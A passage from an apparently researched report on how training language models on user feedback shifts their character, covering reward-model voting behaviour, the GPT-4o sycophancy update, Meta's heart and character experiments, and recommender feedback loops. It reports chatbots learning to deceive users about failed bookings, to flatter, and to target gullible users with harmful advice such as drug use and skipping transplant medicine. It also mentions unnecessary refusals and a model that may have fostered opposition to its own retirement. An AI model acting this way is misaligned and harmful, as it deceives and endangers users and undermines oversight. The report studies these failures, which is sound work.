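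The reference model can therefore preserve an old character despite what users want, which counts against premise 3. Lowering β weakens this effect but gives the majority's preference too much weight. In the example, β = 0.1 takes the model from 10% warm to about 86%, although only 60% of users asked for warmth. A β of roughly 0.16 would give 60%, but a prompt with a different starting probability would need a different β.

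Xiao and colleagues measured how skewed two small open reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, are in practice. They generated two answers to each of many prompts and compared the reference model's probabilities for them. In most pairs one answer was overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length is one likely reason, because an answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. The result is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because a style covers a vast number of possible answers. A model can be equally likely to answer warmly or tersely even if any two particular answers differ enormously in probability.

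Their remedy is to change the penalty so that the best possible model matches the reward model's preferences exactly. They wrote this condition as a differential equation and solved it for the new term. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, the solution is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer. Its average over the model's answers is the entropy, a standard measure of variety. Developers would therefore reward the model for variety instead of penalising its distance from a reference model. The probability of each answer is then proportional to exp(*r*), so if warm answers have 60% support, the model gives them 60% of the time.

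The pure version doesn't work well for language. Almost every possible string of words is nonsense, and without a reference model, nothing steers training away from strings that the reward model never learned to score. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is generally lower for better text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Results were better on Llama-2-7B, but one sample degenerated into the word "thank" repeated over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the new term only for answers that were reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

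With this compromise, the gap between the models' preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match) and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. On Llama, however, perplexity worsened from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer more than doubled in length. The entropy of its answers also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is designed to reward variety. Both models were small even in 2024, and most of the gap remained.

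A perfect match may also be the wrong goal for a developer. If 60% of users like warmth and 40% like terseness, a model that is always warm pleases 60% of users with each answer. A model that is warm 60% of the time, at random, and terse otherwise pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. Matching makes more sense for questions of opinion, where hearing only the majority's view is itself a loss. Xiao and colleagues ask for it only where no single answer is correct. Matching also doesn't correct skewed signals, because a perfectly matched model reproduces the skew.

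### When the majority's favourite loses

Real assistants have more than two possible styles, and adding a third can change the winner. Suppose a developer compares chatty, cordial and clipped styles, and 55% of users like chatty best, then cordial, then clipped. The other 45% like cordial best, then clipped, then chatty. Chatty beats each of the other styles with 55% of the vote, so one might expect a reward model to rank it first.

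It puts cordial first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and with every pair of answers compared equally often, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others:

| Style | Against chatty | Against cordial | Against clipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
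| Cordial | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Clipped | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

This happens because, at the best fit, the reward model predicts the same total number of wins for each answer as it actually had. The answer with the most wins therefore gets the highest score, regardless of which rivals it beat. Cordial beats clipped so often that it has the most wins in total, even though it narrowly loses to chatty.

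Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to this electorate gives a reward model that predicts 63% of people prefer cordial to chatty, when only 45% do. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fit spreads the error across them. If the three styles start out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 makes the model cordial more than 99% of the time. The matching remedy has the same error and would make the model cordial 55% of the time, chatty 33% and clipped 12%, although nobody's first choice was clipped.

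*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. Social choice theorists have long known that a Borda count can fail to select the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head-to-head.

That may not be a fault in the example, where chatty is the last choice of 45% of users and cordial is nobody's last choice. Many people would call cordial a fair compromise. But the rule can also pass over an option that is better by almost any standard. In another example, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. A has by far the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B), and 60% of people prefer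 it to either alternative. B still wins the Borda count, because 90% of people prefer it to C.

This happens because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Their feedback teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but may keep poorer students from finding out how they could afford college.

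A more representative sample might not help the poorer students. If they are also a minority among all applicants, they will be outvoted even when everyone takes part. No algorithm can learn from comparisons alone how much users gain or lose, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two cases. In the first, half the users gain 3 from a new answer and the other half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. The new answer is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the vote is evenly split in both.

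These difficulties don't arise in many everyday cases. If people's differences affect every option in the same random way, so that no option divides them more than another, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. This should roughly hold for clarity or correct spelling. It fails for traits that some people love and others hate, including many character traits.

The winner also depends on which answers the developer compares. Without the clipped style, chatty wins by 55% to 45%. The theorem assumes that raters see all pairs equally often, but real comparisons usually use answers written by the current model. If that model rarely writes clipped answers, few raters will vote on them, and chatty will probably win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that ordinary elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model's answers change as the developer trains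 it. Over repeated rounds, the model's earlier character therefore affects which characters raters can choose between.

Voters can exploit a Borda count. Suppose the chatty majority falsely rank cordial last, below clipped. Cordial's average drops to 45% and clipped's rises to 50%, so chatty wins with 55%. Ordinary users have little reason to plan this, but a few determined users may be able to manipulate a model without a majority. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small volume of malicious feedback could spread false information through a model's responses.

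### When the text reveals the group

So far we have assumed that the reward model has no information about who was choosing. In practice the conversation often provides some. Siththaranjan and colleagues discovered this by accident while studying the effect of pooling judgments from people who use different standards. They used a public collection of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters judged some of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. They expected a reward model trained on both parts to mix the two standards, but it applied the right one to each prompt. Most of the prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to get the assistant to misbehave, so the prompt indicated which standard the raters had used.

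To hide the difference, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The reward model trained on the pooled data then mixed the two standards. The researchers tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on helpfulness preferred the unsafe answer 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and the pooled one 25.1%. The pooled model was also slightly worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts (68.2% correct against 72.6%). The raters differed in their instructions rather than their tastes, and a language model supplied many of the labels, but a reward model would have the same problem with two kinds of user.

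The reward model's score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so training averages people's preferences only where their conversations look alike. If programmers want terse answers about code and bereaved people want warmth, the same reward model can learn both. Tripling the number of programmers needn't make the assistant colder towards the bereaved. A change in the user base matters most where different groups ask for the same thing in similar words, as when a student and a retired teacher both ask why the sky is blue.

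This limits premise 3. Small groups can keep a manner that suits them if they send enough signals for training to pick up the pattern, but a group can also affect a model's behaviour without being close to a majority. A group that makes up 2% of users may supply nearly all of the signals in conversations that have its typical features. If its members reward something harmful, the other 98% can't offset this because they supply few of the signals in those conversations.

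### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They built four kinds of conversation. In one, users with problems such as addiction or anger talked to a chatbot therapist. In the other three, users asked for help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or an opinion on politics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 conversation openings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training.

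For most conversations, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated the chatbot's answer from the user's point of view, on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

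In the first experiments, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. The chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. It told a recovering heroin user that a small dose before an important evening was a great idea, and it encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medicine that prevents organ rejection. When the booking system returned an error, which users couldn't see, the chatbot told them it had booked the table.

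Since it is unlikely that every user would reward such answers, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which some users wanted the chatbot to approve of their harmful plans and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, much like a commercial assistant's memory feature, with hints about whether the person was easily led or independent. Even when only 2% of users wanted approval for harmful plans, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with the others. Williams and colleagues show its replies to two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has lost his temper with his staff and his wife. It praises the independent Mateo for facing up to the harm and offers to look for the causes. It tells the easily led Mateo that his staff and family are weak and that he should show them who is in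 charge.

The theory predicts this. A model earns the highest total rating by behaving badly with the 2% of users who rate that behaviour most highly and well with the other 98%, who would disapprove of it. Training therefore favours a model that can treat the two groups differently.

The word "gullible" in a profile might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use the colours faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullibility. In another, the researchers removed the profiles, and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but did better after a second. In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot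 could only tell the groups apart by how users replied.

In those last two versions, about 75% of the chatbot's conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. When the chatbot can't cleanly tell the groups apart, some of the behaviour that one group rewards reaches the other. The colours also suggest that the chatbot can learn to respond to a trait that goes along with the weakness, rather than to the weakness itself. If people in some region or age group were more likely to reward flattery, their spelling or slang might be enough to make the chatbot flatter them, including those who hate it.

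### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This helped little, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour but did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the fix mainly made the problem harder to notice. The tests were already poor at detecting the problem without the added examples. On one sycophancy test, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before any training on feedback. The test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its bad behaviour.

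They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected answers as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two good versions did not give the sum of their benefits.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed much of the bad behaviour from the training data, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the remaining borderline cases. Presumably the slightly worse answers among them had earned slightly higher ratings, and training amplified the pattern. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all. One user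 wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about the subtitles. After an error that the user couldn't see, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, which an outside reader would probably take for considerate advice.

A developer looking for this kind of behaviour would therefore have to examine conversations like those in the training data, grouped by type of user. Average scores on a public test won't reveal a problem that affects two users in a hundred.

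### How far simulated users can be trusted

The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of users. It can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers told the model playing the gameable users what those users liked. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking system always fails, and in the conversations about risky choices, people who go ahead always enjoy the result. For example, the transplant patient who skips a dose feels wonderful and never reports ending up in hospital.

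The therapy conversations last for a single exchange, so those users have no time to regret anything either. Real users might be furious a week later, or might leave. The ratings were also the chatbot's only source of reward, whereas OpenAI, for instance, combines user feedback with many other signals. Finally, every simulated user rated every answer. If few real users rate answers, a 2% minority in a small product might leave too few ratings for training to learn from, though in a product with hundreds of millions of users it would leave plenty.

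Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as some small fraction of people give feedback of this kind, and it is hard to deny that some do. People like to hear that they are right, often rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. The researchers ruled out a trial on real users because it would be expensive and, for conversations about heroin or organ transplants, ethically doubtful. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator who will judge its answer.

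Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users since. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), a paper on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable people, cites it, so the question is still open and researchers are still working on it.

Better simulations may come first. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing simulated users mostly ignore the psychology behind what people do. They built theirs from 516 psychotherapy cases, modelling how psychological factors affect one another and shape what a person says. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees rated it highest on average for authentic conversation and realistic help-seeking. It also exposed safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and vulnerable users. Narang also worked on the therapy chatbot experiment, and combining the two would be a natural next step.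 A simulated patient who remembers bad advice from the previous week could show whether the chatbot's approval ratings stay high after the advice has had consequences.

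## Changes in character observed in deployed assistants

Studies with simulated users show how training on approval could change a model, but few developers have described how it changed a deployed one. The fullest accounts come from OpenAI and Meta. These accounts bear on premise 2 of the argument for a loop, that users' signals carry real weight in training, and on premise 3, that training follows the groups whose signals count heavily.

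Premise 3 is harder to test, because a model may change in response to the kind of feedback it receives rather than who gives it. If students, office workers and pensioners all press thumbs-up when an assistant flatters them, training on even a perfectly representative sample of ratings will produce an assistant that flatters. The cause would then be the thumbs-up rating itself, which records only whether the user was pleased at that moment. Reweighting the data by user group would help only if some groups reward flattery more than others.

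In each case, it is therefore unclear whether a representative user base giving the same kind of signal would have produced the same change. A developer could test this by training two models on the same set of signals, one with the signals as they arrived and the other with each group weighted to its share of the target population. Neither company has published such a comparison, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

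### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI builds each update of a ChatGPT model by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. By April 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. The next candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that this reward, along with the other changes, had weakened its main check on sycophancy.

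OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and it named memory as another possible cause because memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published results for the same model trained without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from those ratings.

In review, the candidate generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Expert testers had doubts about the model's tone and style, though they didn't mention sycophancy by name, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable A/B tests.

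A later New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, gave a less forgiving account. It reported that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success, and that a candidate labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, however, users' behaviour outweighed the judgment of staff, which strongly supports premise 2.

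OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem, but the trained character remained. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

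A representative user base would probably have rewarded the same flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants also rated the flattering models as better and trusted them more, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI.

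If flattery appeals to people of every age and temperament, a developer can't remove it by giving older users' ratings more weight. The evidence for this broad appeal isn't proof, because an effect can remain after controlling for age and temperament and still be stronger in some groups than in others. A larger share of ratings from those groups would then push a model further towards flattery.

In its first statement, OpenAI also attributed the problem to the feedback signal, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up from any user records only that user's first reaction.

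### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment on premises 2 and 3. Meta ran it on Meta AI, its general assistant, whose users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts had the closest link with whether new users stayed. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the assistant may both give hearts and stay.

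Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. They then trained three chat models that differed only in the weight given to this score. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from expert annotators' judgments and had a combined weight of 1. Users got one of the three models at random, and each model answered at least a million prompts.

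| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 1,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts are a tiny signal, and even at the larger weight they were far from the main reward, but they changed the assistant's manner for everyone who used it. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed almost the same. The two heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. When a user reported a bad day, the original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. A reply that scored higher for hearts told the user that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. The most heavily trained model sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

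The smaller increase in hearts is less certain than the larger one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have sent many. The larger increase is too big to dismiss for these reasons.

The goodbyes almost certainly came from using hearts as the training signal. People tend to give a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. If old and young users both close conversations this way, a representative sample would have taught the model the same habit. The same probably applies to refusals. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores even to proper refusals, and filtering the data hardly helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit this effect.

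The cheerfulness could have come from either source. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and they increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who come for company therefore probably give far more than their share of the hearts, and the cheerfulness may reflect their taste. Someone who asks about a tax rule and gives no heart counts as a zero, whether satisfied or annoyed. If a group of users never gives hearts, the reward model can't learn from their conversations which answers they like, so they get whatever manner the model has learned from other users.

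Inviting a more representative set of people wouldn't fully solve this. They would also give more hearts to a companion than to a tax adviser, so a developer would have to balance the kinds of conversation as well as the kinds of user. Han and colleagues divided their results by type of conversation but not by user, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

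*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the longest public record of one chat product, the AI characters that people create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team made 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025. In each training round, they deployed a model, selected some of the resulting conversations, had annotators judge possible replies, retrained the reward models and trained the next version.

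Before adopting a version, Meta usually gave it to a random 10% of traffic for seven days and compared those users with a control group of the same size. It measured "breadth", roughly how regularly people used the product, and "depth", how much they used it if they used it at all. Seven of the eight versions after launch improved on the model they were tested against, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta assigned users at random, so the models must have caused these differences.

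Depth leaves out everyone who stopped using the product, so a version that drove away its lightest users would raise the average. Breadth counts all users, which partly guards against this. Neither average shows whether everyone chatted a little more or a few people chatted much more.

Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The models also became more likely to go along with requests. Meta wanted these changes, so they weren't drift. The seven-day tests measured use rather than tone, and each version differed from the last in several ways, so it's unclear from the figures which part of the process made the characters more upbeat.

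Because users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering, Nie and colleagues took their primary reward from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Users played smaller roles. They supplied conversations for training, their behaviour in the A/B tests helped decide which versions Meta kept, and two of their signals (thumbs-up and continuing the chat within ten minutes) helped select replies for the next model to imitate. This supports a weaker form of premise 2. It also suggests that a company can get a more upbeat character simply by telling annotators to look for engagement, whoever its users are.

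The team had tried to use users' signals more directly and found four problems:

- **Delay.** Users seldom press thumbs-up on a clarifying question, but they do on the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.
- **Endings.** Thumbs-up often come at the end of a chat, among thanks and good wishes, so training rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy.
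- **Earlier mood.** The reward model relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.
- **Type of activity.** The ratio of positive to negative signals differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.

The first three depend on when and why people click, so they would probably persist even if the user base were representative. The last depends partly on who the users are, because a product with more fans of romantic role-play would collect a different mix of signals.

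Meta's own choice of data produced a much clearer skew. The team wanted to train on difficult prompts, and at first it chose those whose replies had low average scores from the reward model. But the reward model gave lower scores in long conversations regardless of difficulty, and this rule made role-play and romantic prompts four times as common in the training prompts as in the traffic, even though the users hadn't changed. The team then switched to prompts on which the model's different attempts received widely varying scores.

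Other rules limited such imbalances. No character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% of the examples had to be first turns. The team also used stratified sampling, dividing conversations by language, region, purpose and length and drawing a set amount from each group. These amounts matched either the original traffic, which preserves any skew in the user base, or targets set in advance, which can correct it. The published rules include no cap per user, so someone who talks to fifty characters could still count for much more than someone who talks to one.

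Hindi speakers are the best example of a group the process served badly. The model often answered them in English, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and built training examples from failures in live traffic. On a difficult test set, the error rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A larger share of Hindi in the original preference data might have prevented the problem, though the underlying Llama model may also have been biased towards English from the start.

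### The failure of version 12

V12 was the exception among the eight versions. Reward models scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. Successful versions had usually won 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, which came from contractors, researchers and content specialists, V12 won only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth rose 0.05% and depth fell 2.9%. The model also began using far more emojis.

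In the live test, the public used V12 no more than the version before it, so the gap between the two win rates does not show that the model had come to suit the public and not Meta's testers. The reward model's scores were wrong for the same population whose conversations it had learned from. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chat model towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably. A representative user base would not have prevented that. The team has since treated any win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions restored the upward trend.

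### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, but complaints led it to restore the model within days, though only for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Other people complained elsewhere or without the hashtag, but the 381 accounts were a tiny number compared with the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April.

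The campaign later grew. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Posting peaked around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and, this time, didn't reverse its decision.

A small, vocal group therefore got its way in August but not in February, although it was posting more by then. Newer models had taken on some of GPT-4o's warmth in the meantime. OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day, but Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could select a model, so the share was higher among those who had the choice. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even 0.1% of 500 million is half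 a million people, about eighty times the number of accounts that Wu found.

The group's lasting influence is harder to measure. OpenAI responded to the group's feedback partly by adding options, including a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Such options can satisfy one group without changing the default for everyone else. The company also mentioned improvements to personality, which presumably reached all users, but it gave no measurements of how much warmer the default became or how much of that was due to the campaign.

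Complaints don't fit easily into the distinction between signal and composition, because users choose whether to complain. When OpenAI removed a warm model, people who missed it had a reason to post, while those who had found it cloying did not. The posts under the hashtag would therefore have been lopsided even if the user base had been perfectly representative. Asking a random sample of users which model they preferred could have given a different result, since PRISM raters generally preferred answers that sounded less human.

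Not every post was about the model's warmth. Wu found that, among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% appealed to users' rights. Lai also found that many people were angry about losing the ability to choose their model. A developer who responded to these people by making the next default model warmer would have misunderstood their complaint.

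GPT-4o may also have created some of the demand for its return. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several GPT generations, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that happened with GPT-4o, the campaign reflected a preference shift. The model could equally have attracted people who already wanted a warm companion, which would be a composition shift. The posts don't show what their writers wanted before they used GPT-4o, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

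### Whether later rounds correct the errors

Nie and colleagues call their process "self-correcting", which is partly accurate. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 but had settled at around 20% by version 15. On user traffic, they fell from over 20% to under 5%. The burst of emojis in versions 11 and 12 also subsided. But the process relied on staff, who noticed the emojis, rewrote the annotators' guidelines and changed the mix of training data.

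Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested in a controlled setting whether repeated rounds of RLHF help. Overoptimisation, which happened to V12, is when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should represent stops rising or falls. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of every answer, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of a human labeller and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. In each of four rounds, a small chat model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large reward model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and then a new chat model.

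In the first round, the true score fell below zero when training moved the chat model far from its starting point. Later rounds did better because the labeller had already judged the kind of answers that the previous round had learned to exploit. The most reliable method kept the preference data from every round and started each new chat model from the same early checkpoint. The benefits levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

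Continuing training from the latest chat model worked much worse. The model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, which the researchers attribute to a loss of variety in its answers. Blending the latest model with its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Meta seems to use the safer method, since Nie and colleagues describe training as starting from the original Llama 3.1 model.

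Old habits can still return through the training prompts, even without users liking them. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so that it could neither reward nor punish them, and trained the chat model for 120 steps. The average number of emojis per reply rose anyway, from 0.2 to 0.48, because the prompts were real conversations that contained the characters' earlier replies, and the model copied their style.

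The simulated labeller in Wolf and colleagues' experiments also had one fixed taste, which the chat model couldn't change, and more rounds brought the reward model closer to that taste. If real users' ratings favour flattery, more rounds should likewise bring the reward model closer to that preference, because they can correct errors in how it predicts the ratings but not bias in the ratings themselves.

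A model that learns from flawed signals every night may get steadily worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of them, the model spent each day shopping for simulated customers in an online store and trained each night on the attempts that had been accepted. When acceptance depended on whether the purchase actually matched the request, the model's score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week, and in the one such life that lasted a year, it ended at 61. When the model judged its own work after hearing the customer's reaction, its score reached 52 in about six days, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

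The most sudden declines followed polite reactions to failed work. Kongsilp built a separate judge that read only the customer's request and reaction. One version mistook remarks like "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of five lives collapsed after a single night of learning from one to three such failures. A stricter version waited for a clear verdict. Four of its five lives did well for two weeks but then declined, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. The lessons were still mostly correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with twenty when the model learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know why the skill faded.

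In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and they often thanked it for work it hadn't done. About 80% of the lessons taken from their reactions were failures, and the larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% in 30 days. When lessons were instead judged by the true outcome, the same model still fell to 13%, possibly because nearly three quarters of its lessons concerned airlines. It improved on airline tasks and got worse on the others, though with three runs per condition this could partly be chance.

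These models were hundreds of times smaller than a commercial assistant, they learned a skill rather than a way of behaving, and nobody intervened when they began to fail. The polite customers are still relevant to the question of signal and composition, because a more representative user base would also include some people who thank a model when it hasn't helped them, and one with unusually many of them would teach a model more failures.

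Kongsilp could check each reaction against a purchase or a database record. No such record exists for tone, and the closest thing Meta had was how much people used each version. A drop in use revealed the problem with V12. That measure would not have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which had done well with test users before launch, and another round judged the same way would have kept the flattery.

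## What recommender research found about retraining on one's own users

Researchers have studied repeated retraining for much longer in recommender systems than in chat assistants. Recommender systems choose which products, songs or videos to show each person, and companies regularly retrain them on what people clicked, watched or bought after earlier recommendations. The results bear on premise 4 of the argument for a loop, that a model's behaviour changes its users in a way that strengthens the original skew. They also add a route the premise leaves out. A system can change the signals it receives even if no users leave and nobody's tastes change, because people can respond only to what it shows them.

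### How suggestions shape the next clicks

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two film watchers, one who likes dramas and horror and one who likes dramas and science fiction. A recommender happens to show both a drama first. Both rate it highly, so the recommender shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly. Soon their tastes look identical in the data. Every rating is sincere, but neither person has had a chance to rate the horror and science fiction films on which they differ.

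A recommendation platform treats clicks as evidence of what people like, although its own earlier recommendations partly caused those clicks. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls this problem algorithmic confounding.

Confounding also distorts the tests developers use to choose a new system. A new system tested on records collected by the old one can score well just by resembling the old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a very small minority of heavily recommended items could reverse a result that held across most of the data.

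### A hundred simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round for 100 rounds. Ten new items arrived every round, and no user could choose the same item twice. Each user had fixed tastes across 20 attributes, some of them much more common than others. Users could judge quite accurately how much they would enjoy an item, but they also favored items higher in the recommended list. The simulation multiplied each item's apparent value by its rank to the power of −0.8, and the user took the item with the highest result. To be chosen over the first item in the list, the tenth had to seem over six times as valuable to the user.

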